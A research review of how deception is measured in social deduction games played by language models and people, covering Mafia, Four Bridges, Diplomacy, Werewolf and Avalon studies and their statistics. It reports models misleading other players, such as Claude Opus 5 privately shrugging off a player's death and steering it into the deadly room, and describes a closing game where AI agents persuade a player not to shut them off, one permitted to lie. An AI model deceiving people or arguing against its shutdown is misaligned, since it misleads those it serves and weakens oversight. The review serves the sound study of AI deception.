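*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) draws a conclusion about how well AI players deceive from 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 28 games between people. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcripts, with the roles removed, and asked it to name the two mafiosi in each game. They treated a lower detection rate as a sign of better deception, but they had no receiver label, meaning a record of whether the players themselves thought they were being deceived.

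The human games came from *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), for which Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recruited players online and gave them invented names. Kao and colleagues cut off each game's transcript after each day of play, which made 111 transcripts from the AI games and 87 from the human games.

| | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafioso | 52% | 59% |
| Expected from guessing | 38% | 40% |
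| Detector named both mafiosi | 8% | 13% |
| Expected from guessing | 2% | 3% |

Kao and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the AI players deceived more effectively than people. Even if every transcript were an independent test, the difference between 52% and 59% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The transcripts aren't independent, since several come from each game. The order also reversed on the fourth day, when the detector named at least one mafioso in 78% of AI games and 62.5% of human games, though only 17 games lasted that long.

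The AI and human games differ in ways that have little to do with lying. The AI players sent an average of 269 messages per game, each about 110 words long, while people sent 73 messages of about six words. An AI game therefore ran to nearly 30,000 words and a human game to about 430. Kao and colleagues rejected the idea that the AI transcripts were too long for the detector to handle, because the detector's accuracy generally rose when it was given more days of play.

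But the mafiosi also kill someone the night before each extra day, and the victim can't be a mafioso. In a ten-player game, someone who guesses at random but rules out the victims will name at least one mafioso 46% of the time after two nights and 52% after three. The detector's results could therefore have improved even if it got no better at detecting lies.

People's silence may also have helped the detector. In the full set of 44 human games, 69 of the 72 players who never said anything were innocent bystanders. Ignoring the silent players would leave a reader about eight people to choose from, which raises the chance of naming at least one mafioso by guessing to about 46%. Kao and colleagues dropped 16 games because of technical problems or people not voting, so there may be less silence in the 28 games they used. Still, this clue could account for most of the difference between the AI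 and human games.

Because the detector judges the games afterwards, its results also don't show whether the mafiosi fooled the other players. Those players might have suspected a mafioso it missed, or all believed one it identified. Both sets of games include the players' votes. Votes are weak evidence of belief, but comparing how often the innocent players voted for a mafioso would have come closer to measuring successful deception.

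### Separating the liar from the listener

A lie may succeed because the liar is skilful, because the listener is gullible, or because a player who knows the truth fails to speak up. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed a small version of Mafia to separate these explanations. It starts with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. There is only one night, during which the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then discuss for two rounds and vote.

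The mafioso and the detective will normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game. The villager's vote is an unusually good receiver label because the villager wants only to find the mafioso and has just two suspects, so the vote shows which of them it thinks is more likely to be lying. Being generally suspicious gives the villager no advantage, because it must still choose between the two.

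Costa and Vicente give each model a score for deceiving as the mafioso (m), disclosing as the detective (d) and detecting as the villager (v). If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v(m − d).

The mafioso wins half the time if its score m equals the detective's score d, or if the villager's detection score v is zero. If the detective's score is one point higher than the mafioso's, the mafioso wins 27% of games against a villager with a detection score of 1, and 12% against a villager with a score of 2.

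Ten models, mostly from 2025, played 14,000 games, of which the mafiosi won 35%. The best detector, Grok 3 Mini, voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it was "leaning toward believing" the detective and then voted against her. A researcher who took the receiver label from that public message would have recorded the opposite of its vote.

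The disclosure scores show why the number of believed lies can be a misleading measure of how well a model lies. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini almost always revealed what it knew in the first round. In 70% of its games as the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. A mafioso playing against Llama often had no accusation to answer, so its success is weak evidence of how well it lied. Speaking order also mattered, and mafiosi won 41% of games when they spoke last.

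Costa and Vicente tested their formula by predicting results for combinations of models they had left out when fitting it. The average squared error was 0.0073, 77% lower than the error from predicting a 50% chance every time. That baseline is easy to beat because the mafiosi won only 35% of games. By the study's own figures, predicting 35% every time would give an error of about 0.010, which the formula reduces by only about a quarter. Some error is unavoidable because each observed result comes from just 100 games. Even so, the scores are better read as a rough summary of these games than as fixed abilities that would carry over to other games.

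### Deception without a deceptive role

A mafioso has to deceive to play properly, so these results are better evidence of models' ability to deceive than of their inclination to do so. In *Four Bridges*, the game in which one of four players learns which room is deadly, Casey and colleagues didn't tell anyone to deceive. A player alone in a safe room scores 2 points, two players who share one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. A player who enters the deadly room loses a point. The informed player can warn everybody and still score 2 by claiming a safe room for itself. However, the researchers told every player to maximise its score and told the informed player that its knowledge was private, which could have encouraged it to keep quiet.

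Each of eight models was the informed player in 49 runs. Casey and colleagues classified 73% of the runs as deceptive. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In nearly all of these runs, the informed player either proposed the deadly room to someone else or withheld what it knew. In one, Claude Opus 5 noted privately that whoever took the deadly room would die but "that's not my problem," then suggested a room for each player and assigned the deadly one to another player.

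Casey and colleagues classed only one of the 392 runs as deceptive because of a false statement about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. In three more, the informed player offered to take the deadly room and then went elsewhere. If they had counted only false statements and false offers, the deception rate would have been about 1% instead of 73%, so the higher figure depends heavily on their broad definition. But the narrower definition would leave out conduct that most people would call deceptive, such as directing an unsuspecting player to the deadly room.

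Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, also found few outright falsehoods, even though some of their players did have deceptive roles. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which secret impostors kill the other crew members, using an older Meta model, Llama 3.2. The impostors mostly deceived with vague or hedged statements, so fact-checking would have missed most of the deception. They deceived this way more often under pressure from the other players, but it didn't reliably help them win.

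Casey and colleagues didn't record whether players suspected the misleading proposals in *Four Bridges*, so we can't calculate a hit rate. They did record how players responded to honest warnings, which shows how often players doubted the truth. In the 79 runs where the informed player behaved honestly, 237 players received a warning. About half challenged it, asked for a justification or questioned its credibility aloud. Of those who did, 44% went into the deadly room, compared with 21% of the others.

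Overall, about a third of the players who received a warning still entered the deadly room. The share would have been the same without a warning if the informed player had taken a safe room and the other three had spread out over the remaining rooms. The doubters entered the deadly room more often than this, and the others less often.

The doubt may not have caused the whole difference, because players who already wanted a particular room had a reason to dispute a warning about it. But only 15 of the 237 had been assigned the deadly room in someone's plan when the first warning came, and those players were less likely than the rest to express doubt. More than half of the doubters stayed out of the room, so public doubt was an imperfect sign of disbelief.

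Their doubts were reasonable, because the players didn't know that anyone had inside information, and a player who wanted a room to itself would have a motive to call it deadly. In another version of the game, Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew which room was deadly, without saying who. The share of honest runs in which somebody entered that room fell from 88% to 0.4%, or one run in 229.

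The same sentence sharply reduced deceptive behaviour by the informed players in six of the eight models, but the number of runs that Casey and colleagues classed as false statements rose from 1 to 42. In nearly all of these, the informed player denied having the information. Once the other players knew to ask, staying silent was no longer a reliable way to keep the secret.

Whether listeners believed an honest warning also seems to have depended on how it was written. Casey and colleagues made two more honest versions of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, one by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote and the other by giving it extra training. Both versions were honest in more than 90% of runs and usually warned the others several times. Yet 37% of the players who received warnings from the trained version expressed doubt, compared with 4% for the adjusted version, whose warnings were longer.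 The listeners were copies of the same model in both cases, so differences between listeners can't explain the gap.

### What researchers recorded when people played

People have played far more of these games than language models have, but most collections of human games don't record whether players believed the messages they received. Ibraheem and colleagues recorded 44 games of Mafia with 421 players and 2,162 messages. Their data include each player's role, messages and votes, but not what players believed. Many of the mafiosi's deceptive remarks made hardly any checkable claim, such as "It's a little early to tell" from a player who knew everyone's role.

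*The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) covers the forum games mentioned earlier, in which players also vote on whom to eliminate and a moderator announces each eliminated player's role. The players discuss their suspicions at length, but these discussions can't replace private reports of belief, because the mafiosi only pretend to suspect other players.

*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) presents data from 20 six-player Avalon games. The data include the players' 2,384 messages, their true roles and what they believed about one another's roles as the game went on. The researchers also labelled the kinds of lies that evil players told. They compare their dataset with one from One Night Werewolf, a shorter version of Werewolf. That dataset has labels for the players' methods of persuasion, but the researchers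 don't mention any belief reports in it.

A newer collection of Avalon games looks similar but can't show how often players are fooled. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an investigator's suspicion of every other player, from minimal to extreme, for 1,000 rounds in 250 games. But for nearly all the games, a program fixed the roles, votes and mission results, and language models then wrote what the players said. Each speaker had an assigned tactic, such as a half-truth or a bold falsehood, so the sender labels are unusually precise. The investigator's suspicions also came from a model, and a second model chose which version of its reasoning to keep. Saad and colleagues made the collection to train lie detectors, and every detector they trained did better on 20 games between people than the same model without the training.

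The beliefs recorded in the human Avalon games are about roles, so they don't show directly whether a player believed a particular message. A player may be sure that someone is evil and still accept what that person says about an earlier vote. But researchers could compare what each player believed before and after an evil player's lie, much as Yang and colleagues did with language models. Only 30 different people played in the 20 games, so a few gullible or perceptive players could greatly affect the result.

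## Measuring the gap between perceived and actual deception

These studies measure several things that could be called the gap between perceived and actual deception. The simplest, the rate gap, was only −0.2 percentage points in the nine Diplomacy games that Peskov and colleagues used for training, yet receivers in the two test games missed about four lies in five.

These results are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel. If p is the base rate of lies, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

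rate gap = (1 − p)F − p(1 − H).

The gap is the percentage of all messages that were truthful but receivers doubted, minus the percentage that were lies but receivers believed. It is zero whenever the two percentages are equal, whether both are 1% or 40%.

The gap also changes with the amount of lying. Receivers in the test games caught 20% of lies and doubted about 5.5% of truths. At those rates, the gap would be about +5 points if 1% of messages were lies, zero if 6% were, and −37 points if half were. A researcher who looked only at the gap might call the same people paranoid, accurate or gullible. In practice, people would probably become more suspicious if half of their messages were lies, but the gap would still depend on both their judgement and the senders' behaviour.

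Overall accuracy, the share of messages on which the two labels agree, has a similar problem. The Park–Levine model calculates it as the accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus the accuracy on lies times the share of lies. This gives about 88% for the test games. A player who believed every message would have been right 92% of the time without catching any lies. If half of the messages had been lies, the same receivers would have scored only 57%.

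Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. As the model predicts, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages. This held for people in the conversation and for observers, and for acquaintances and strangers. A difference in accuracy between two games may therefore show only that people lied more in one of them.

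### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well receivers distinguish lies from truths and how readily they suspect deception in general. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as hearing a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among its other uses.

Signal detection theory assumes that each message seems more or less suspicious to the receiver. Some truths sound shifty and some lies sound sincere. Truths are assumed to form one bell curve on this scale of suspicion and lies another, which sits further up the scale if the receiver has any ability to detect lies. The receiver calls a message a lie if it seems more suspicious than some threshold. The hit rate is the share of lies above that threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths above it. Lowering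 the threshold raises both rates without making the receiver any better at telling lies from truths.

Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width):

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has p percent of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half of the area is to the left of the average, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

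In the Diplomacy test games, receivers caught 42 of 207 lies, or 20.3%, and z(20.3%) is −0.83. They doubted about 124 of 2,268 truthful messages, or 5.5%, and z(5.5%) is −1.60. So

d′ = −0.83 − (−1.60) = 0.77.

The response threshold uses the same two numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov call it the criterion, c, and define it as the distance from the neutral point, where the receiver favours neither answer:

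c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

For the test games, c is 1.22, where positive values mean the receiver leans towards believing and negative values towards suspicion. These players had some ability to recognise lies, but they needed a lot of evidence before calling anything a lie.

A receiver who caught 93% of lies and doubted 31% of truths would have a d′ of 2. People in laboratory studies do far worse. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who on average caught 47% of lies and doubted 39% of truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. The paper's own figure of about 0.40 is a different statistic, which compares average accuracy with the differences between judges.

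### Four sets of results

The table applies these formulas to counts from Peskov and colleagues, the Cicero games of Wongkamjan and colleagues, and the Werewolf games of Agarwal and colleagues. The last row uses Ganzfried's solution for poker with a pot-sized bet. The values of d′ and c were calculated from the published counts and were not reported in the studies. The false-alarm rate in the first row is approximate because it comes from the players' F1 score of 22.5.

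| | Base rate | Hit rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Rate gap (points) | d′ | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, test games | 8.4% | 20% | 80% | about 5.5% | −1.7 | about 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Diplomacy, people to people in the Cicero games | 2.0% | 11% | 89% | 7% | +5.1 | about 0.25 | 1.3 |
| *WOLF*, AI players | 72% | 57% | 43% | 44% | −18 | about 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Poker at equilibrium, pot-sized bet | 33% | 50% | 50% | 50% | +17 | 0 | 0.0 |

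Measured by d′, the liars in the Diplomacy test games were easier to catch than the models in *WOLF*, even though the Diplomacy players missed 80% of lies and the models missed 43%. The models caught more lies because they suspected about half of all statements. If they had raised their threshold until they doubted only 5.5% of truths, as the Diplomacy players did, they would have caught about 10% of lies, half the players' rate.

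Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would hide this difference, because it gives about 15 points for the Diplomacy players and 13 for the models. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this subtraction still mixes skill with threshold. A small shift in suspicion carries many messages over the threshold near the middle of a bell curve, where most messages fall, but only a few in the tail. Going from 5.5% to 20% therefore takes a larger difference between lies and truths than going from 44% to 57%.

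If every judgement is an independent test, chance would not easily explain the difference between the figures for Diplomacy and *WOLF*. The margin of error for d′ is then about 0.2 for the Diplomacy test games, 0.1 for *WOLF* and 0.5 for the Cicero games, which contained only 45 lies between people. The players in the Cicero games may therefore have had no ability to detect lies, or almost as much as the players in 2020. The true margins are wider because the same players made many of the judgements and several *WOLF* listeners judged each statement.

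The labels also differ. Diplomacy players marked their messages as they sent them, though players in the Cicero games had a broader idea of lying and a "neutral" option. *WOLF*'s speakers assessed their statements afterwards and counted omissions and hedging as deception. If many of the statements they called deceptive were merely cautious, no listener could have distinguished them well from truthful ones, and d′ would be low for that reason.

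In the poker row, a "hit" is only a call, so the rate gap and the threshold don't describe what the opponent believed. The d′ of zero is more informative because it reflects that bluffs and strong hands look identical to the opponent.

The d′ in each row is specific to its senders, receivers and available information. The Diplomacy players could compare a message with what other players had told them. If they had seen only the message, their d′ might have been lower even with the same liars.

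### When the curves have different widths

The comparison also depends on an assumption that researchers can't check for Diplomacy. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal distributions of equal width. Testing this requires graded answers, and the Diplomacy receivers could only answer yes or no.

The assumption that the two curves are equally wide may be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether three models could tell facts from errors in 168,000 trials. All three had curves of unequal width. The ratio of the widths, which would be 1 if they were equal, was between 0.52 and 0.63 for the models trained to follow instructions, compared with about 0.8 for human recognition memory.

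If the same is true of *WOLF*'s listeners, and the truths' curve is only 0.6 times as wide as the lies' curve, some lies would seem extremely suspicious, and a listener with a high threshold would still catch them. At the Diplomacy players' false-alarm rate, the models would catch about 24% of lies instead of 10%, slightly more than the players did. Cacioli's models weren't judging lies, so there is no reason to expect a ratio of 0.6 in *WOLF*, but any ratio below about 0.7 would put the models ahead of the players. *WOLF*'s listeners gave suspicion scores from 0 to 1, so researchers could estimate the game's ratio from the released logs.

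A language model's threshold can also move a lot with little change in its accuracy. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) had models judge statements using different psychological theories of lying. The models called 32% of statements true when using the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, and 88% when using Levine's truth-default theory. Yet average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for every theory. An AI receiver's miss rate may therefore depend more on its instructions than on how well the liar lied.

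### What a suspicion is worth

The chance that a suspected message is a lie depends partly on the base rate of lies. In the Diplomacy test games, the odds that any given message was a lie were 207 to 2,268, or about 1 to 11. A suspicion multiplies these odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 3.7 here. The odds for a suspected message were therefore about 1 to 3, so about one suspicion in four was correct.

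In *WOLF*, a listener's suspicion multiplied the odds that a statement was deceptive by only 1.3, but 77% of suspicions were correct because most statements were deceptive. If the *WOLF* listeners and the Diplomacy players had swapped base rates of deception and kept their own hit and false-alarm rates, about 11% of the *WOLF* listeners' suspicions would have been correct, compared with about 90% of the Diplomacy players' suspicions.

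This helps to explain why the Diplomacy players' high threshold was reasonable. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, they would have caught 65% of the lies (about 135) but doubted 35% of the truthful messages (nearly 800), so only one suspicion in seven would have been correct. Distrusting a third of the honest messages they received would have been too damaging for players who needed allies.

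The same choice arises with automated detectors. *Should I Trust You?* tested several on 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 80 of which were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, flagged nearly half of the messages. It caught 55% of the lies, but only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, barely above the 8% expected from random flagging. The study's own detector combined the wording of a message with estimates of what each player would gain or lose from the proposed moves. It caught only 24% of the lies, but 19 of the 20 messages it flagged were lies.

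That detector's miss rate was 76%, close to the 80% for human players in the test games, but its warnings were far more reliable. Comparing only the miss rates would hide most of its advantage. The comparison is rough because the two sets of messages differ, and the detector's false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake.

Lies were also more common in this sample than in the full dataset, where they made up 4.9% of messages. At that base rate, about 92% of the detector's warnings would be correct, compared with about 6% of Llama's. If the detector had made three false alarms in the sample instead of one, about 79% of its warnings would be correct at that base rate.

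When listeners give a probability instead of a verdict, researchers can check whether the suspicions are calibrated. If a listener is well calibrated, about 60% of the statements they give a suspicion of 0.6 are deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues evaluate the suspicions in *WOLF* with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the suspicion and the truth (1 for a deceptive statement, 0 for a truthful one). Lower scores are better. The scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the role. A listener who ignored every statement and always answered 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and one who always answered 0.72, the base rate of deception in the main table, would have scored about 0.20.

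Agarwal and colleagues describe the suspicion scores as predictive but underconfident. On average, the models suspected less deception than there was, but raising all their scores would not make them better at telling lies from truths. Agarwal and colleagues also point to values of about 0.75 for the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how often suspicions are correct at different thresholds. Random suspicion would have scored about 0.72, because deception was common in their data, but they treat 0.75 as a good result on the grounds that deception is relatively rare.

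A listener can be perfectly calibrated without being able to detect any lies. The poker opponent in the table believes that each bet has a one-in-three chance of being a bluff, and a third of the bets are bluffs. Their Brier score is 0.22, better than the *WOLF* listeners', but they cannot tell which bets are bluffs. As Cacioli points out, common measures of calibration mix the ability to discriminate with a general tendency towards confidence or caution.

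### Belief misalignment

The measures so far concern whether the receiver suspected a lie. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, instead ask how much further from the truth the listener's beliefs are after a conversation. They call this belief misalignment and define it as

(1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖).

Here φ is a list of the facts, each written as 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about those facts are b₀ before the speaker says anything and bₙ after the speaker's n messages. The vertical bars denote the sum of the differences between belief and truth over all the facts. If a listener starts out right about five facts and is wrong about two of them after four messages, the score is (2 − 0)/4 = 0.5. The score is negative if the listener learns the truth.

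Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure in four tasks. A seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient on boosting energy, and a charity worker asked for a donation. In the fourth, Deal or No Deal, two players divided books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. Language models played both sides, and another model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

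Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deception, from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. A language model's count of deceptive messages correlated at 0.67, and its count of false statements at 0.61. This is fair evidence that people care about misleading effects as well as falsehoods.

The evidence that belief misalignment beats every alternative isn't strong. "Deceptive regret", which measures how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, had a correlation of 0.74, and 60 conversations are too few to conclude much from the difference. The raters were also judging other people's conversations, so their ratings show what observers find deceptive, not what a listener suspected at the time.

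In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a charity worker talks enthusiastically about a planned community kitchen in Kenya and avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. The count of deceptive messages is zero, but belief misalignment is 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues say the omission led the donor to believe that the charity had already helped 100 children, but according to the listed beliefs, the donor thought so before the conversation. The formula counts only changes in belief, so this one adds nothing to the score.

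The 0.25 comes from two other errors, spread over eight updates of the donor's beliefs. According to the model that estimated those beliefs, the donor ends up believing that the charity has high administrative costs and no longer believing that it is planning the kitchen. A charity worker seeking a donation would hardly want either result, and this one had described the kitchen throughout, so the model probably made a mistake.

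A nutritionist's conversation has a similar problem. It scores 0.33 because the patient ends up wrong about two facts. The first is that cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy, which is true in this version of the task. Abdulhai and colleagues blame the nutritionist's hedged answer about carbohydrates, but the listed beliefs show that the patient had already stopped believing this after the first message, which was about protein. The patient also ends up wrong about whether exercise boosts energy, although the nutritionist recommended exercise twice, including in the final message. Errors like these may partly average out over thousands of conversations, but they make the score for a single conversation unreliable.

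The average scores, rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, run from 0.36 for Deal or No Deal to 0.51 for the charity task. They are not the share of messages that were deceptive. If the rescaling was linear over the whole possible range, 0.5 would mean that the listener's beliefs were as accurate as before, and an average below 0.5 would mean that listeners had become better informed.

### When suspicion and misalignment disagree

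Abdulhai and colleagues didn't tell the listener to expect deception, and their theory assumes a listener who believes nearly everything the speaker says. The score is therefore closer to measuring how much the speaker would mislead a trusting person than a suspicious one. They acknowledge that a sceptical listener would lower the score, and that one who reads too much into minor cues would raise it.

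A listener can believe a lie without becoming less accurate. In Sartre's *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators about where his comrade is, but the place he names turns out to be correct. If they believe him, a researcher would record a missed lie, but the interrogators' belief misalignment would be negative because they now know where the comrade is. A lie that only confirms a listener's existing mistake would have a belief misalignment of zero.

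An honest but mistaken speaker can also make a listener's beliefs less accurate without deceiving anyone. A listener who is too suspicious may doubt an honest warning and end up with a false belief. In Diplomacy, Peskov and colleagues would label a doubted honest message "Cassandra", whereas a high misalignment score could make it look like successful deception.

Suspicion doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. A Werewolf player may be certain that an accuser is lying about their own role and still have no idea who the other werewolf is, but the suspicion still counts as a success in the hit rate.

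In Ganzfried's poker game, the two measures differ even though the opponent reasons perfectly. Before a bet, the opponent thinks the bettor has a 50% chance of holding the winning hand. After a pot-sized bet, this rises to 67%, because only one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent's belief has then moved 17 points further from the truth if the bet is a bluff, or 17 points closer if the hand is strong. The opponent's suspicion is the same in both cases, and it is exactly right on average. Belief misalignment captures how far the bluff misled the opponent on that hand, but any perfectly reasoning opponent with the same information would have been misled just as much.

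## Lies the victim missed and lies no one could detect

The opponent in Ganzfried's poker game could not have done better, because a bluff looked exactly like a bet on a strong hand. A Diplomacy player who believes a lie, however, may have overlooked signs of it. The hit rate and d′ can't distinguish these cases, since both are low whether receivers miss good signs of lying or there are none to notice.

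### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which dates from the 1950s, can separate them. A receiver can't see a sender's intentions, and has to judge them through a "lens" of observable signs, such as hedging, a long apology or an unusually generous offer. A researcher records these signs in many messages, then uses them to make two predictions about each message: whether the sender was lying, and whether the receiver suspected a lie. Psychologists who came after Brunswik put the relationship into an equation:

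r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the receiver's accuracy, measured as the correlation between suspicion and actual lying. Rₑ is how well the signs predict lying. Rₛ is how well the same signs predict the receiver's suspicions, so it is high if the receiver uses them consistently. G is the correlation between the two predictions, and it is high if the receiver relies on the right signs. The second half of the equation covers anything not on the researcher's list. C is above zero if, for example, the receiver has learned the truth from another player.

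The invented figures below, with C set to zero, show three ways for a receiver to be equally inaccurate.

| Receiver | Signs predict lying (Rₑ) | Uses signs consistently (Rₛ) | Uses the right signs (G) | Accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the wrong signs | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Judges erratically | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Has hardly any signs to use | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

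A perfectly consistent receiver who used the right signs would have an accuracy equal to Rₑ. Better judgement could therefore raise accuracy to 0.80 for both the erratic receiver and the one who looks at the wrong signs. The receiver with hardly any signs could not get above 0.08 without new information.

The model describes sets of messages, so it can't show whether one particular lie left a sign. Rₑ also depends on which signs the researcher thought to record. If hedges and pronouns don't predict lying, a researcher who also records the board position might still find a sign that does.

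Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to test the popular explanation that people are bad at catching lies because they look for the wrong things. They first combined 153 samples to see which of 66 behaviours went with judgements of deception. People tended to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). The correlation with eye contact was much weaker (−0.15), although people often say that liars look away.

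Hartwig and Bond compared the behaviours that made people suspicious with those that accompanied real lies. The two sets were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another, and the match was very close in their lens model analysis (a high G). They concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that accuracy is low mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. But most of this research asked people to judge strangers from how they spoke and behaved. A Diplomacy player may have weeks of letters from the same person, and can ask a third player whether a story is true.

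Senders also differ in how honest they seem, whether or not they are lying. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, analysed 247 samples and found that this affected the result of a judgement more than any other difference between individuals. People hardly differed in their ability to detect lies, with a standard deviation between judges of less than one percentage point after allowing for chance.

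When many people believe a liar, the reason may be the liar's honest manner rather than especially well-made lies. An honest manner would make the liar's truthful messages more believable too, so to distinguish the two explanations, a researcher needs to know how often receivers doubted those truthful messages.

### A second detector for the same lies

A more direct way to check whether a missed lie left any sign is to give the message to another detector. Peskov and colleagues did this by running their best computer model on the 207 lies in their two Diplomacy test games.

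| | Model caught it | Model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receiver caught it** | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| **Receiver missed it** | 28 | 137 | 165 |
| **Total** | 38 | 169 | 207 |

The model flagged 17% of the 165 lies that had fooled their receivers. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since the model also flagged truthful messages. The published counts imply that it flagged about 99 of the roughly 2,144 truths that receivers had believed, or 4.6%. (The receivers and the model both judged 2,045 truths correctly. At least one of them got the other 223 wrong, and receivers had doubted about 124 of those, which leaves about 99 that only the model got wrong.) At that rate, a model that couldn't detect lies would have flagged about eight of the missed lies. The model flagged about 20 more than that, which is evidence that some of the missed lies contained signs that a fairly simple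 program could find in 2020.

The model caught 24% of the lies that receivers had caught and 17% of those they had missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If receivers had also doubted every message the model flagged, they would have caught 70 lies instead of 42, but doubted 223 truths instead of about 124.

The receivers and the model had different information. The model was given the message, the earlier messages in the same conversation and the difference in the two players' supply centres, but not what either player had written to anybody else. The earlier messages helped it detect lies. When France told Austria that it was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey, Austria believed the lie, and a version of the model given only that message failed to detect it. Another version, which was also given an earlier question about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating,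 detected the lie.

Both receivers and the model were better at detecting lies when liars were specific. Half of the messages that both identified as lies contained the word "support", the game's term for helping another player's unit. The word was rare in the other groups of lies. In a simpler model based on individual words, "sincerely" and "frankly" were signs of a lie, while "dude" and "man" were signs of the truth.

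Programs that rely mostly on wording have improved modestly since 2020. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on the same dataset, using the wording of messages and some facts about the game. Its F1 scores for lies and truths averaged 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the players in the 2020 test games.

### Offers that are too good to be true

CTRL-D, the detector in *Should I Trust You?*, looks for a different kind of sign: whether the sender would gain by breaking the promise. A program first translates a message into the moves it proposes for each player. The detector then uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well a country will do after a given set of moves. It calculates three quantities:

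- bait = receiver's prospects (follows, sender keeps word) − receiver's prospects (refuses, sender keeps word)
- switch = receiver's prospects (follows, sender keeps word) − receiver's prospects (follows, sender betrays)
- edge = sender's prospects (receiver follows, sender betrays) − sender's prospects (receiver refuses, sender betrays)

The bait is what the receiver would gain if the offer were honest, the switch is what they would lose if betrayed, and the edge is what the sender gains by fooling them. In one example, Italy falsely tells France that it will move an army from Tyrolia to Munich. France believes this and loses Burgundy and then Marseilles to Germany. If France had recognized the lie, it could have defended Burgundy. Because a profitable betrayal gives the sender a reason to lie but doesn't show that they are lying, a classifier combines the three quantities with the wording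 of the message.

In the sample of 1,000 messages, which contained 80 lies, CTRL-D caught 19 lies with one false alarm, while the 2020 model caught about 14 with roughly 39 false alarms. CTRL-D caught only a few more lies, but its warnings were correct far more often. One passage in the paper gives a lower precision for the 2020 model, which would mean even more false alarms, but the figure used here fits the model's reported F1 score.

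Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 proposed no explicit move, so it had nothing to evaluate. When the researchers corrected the translated moves for the other 20 by hand, it caught five more. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany honored even though it could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia.

These results can't be added to the table of 207 lies. Peskov and colleagues tested their model on two complete games it had not seen in training. The later researchers took their 1,000 messages from across the dataset, so CTRL-D may have learned from other messages in the same conversations, which would make its task easier. They also don't report how many of the 19 lies had fooled their receivers, though someone could work this out from the receivers' labels in the dataset.

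In a second test, on a much larger set of games from Meta, human reviewers compared senders' promises with their orders and confirmed 73% of CTRL-D's warnings. However, some of those promises may have been made in good faith.

### Signs that people did not use

In a game that researchers ran at an Italian science festival, visitors had to work out which of two AI agents was deceiving them. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes three mysteries used in the game, including one about an offensive email sent from a festival's account. A player could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to shut one of them off. Both agents were copies of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and both had instructions to persuade the player to keep them running. One had to tell the truth, while the other could lie whenever it judged that lying would help.

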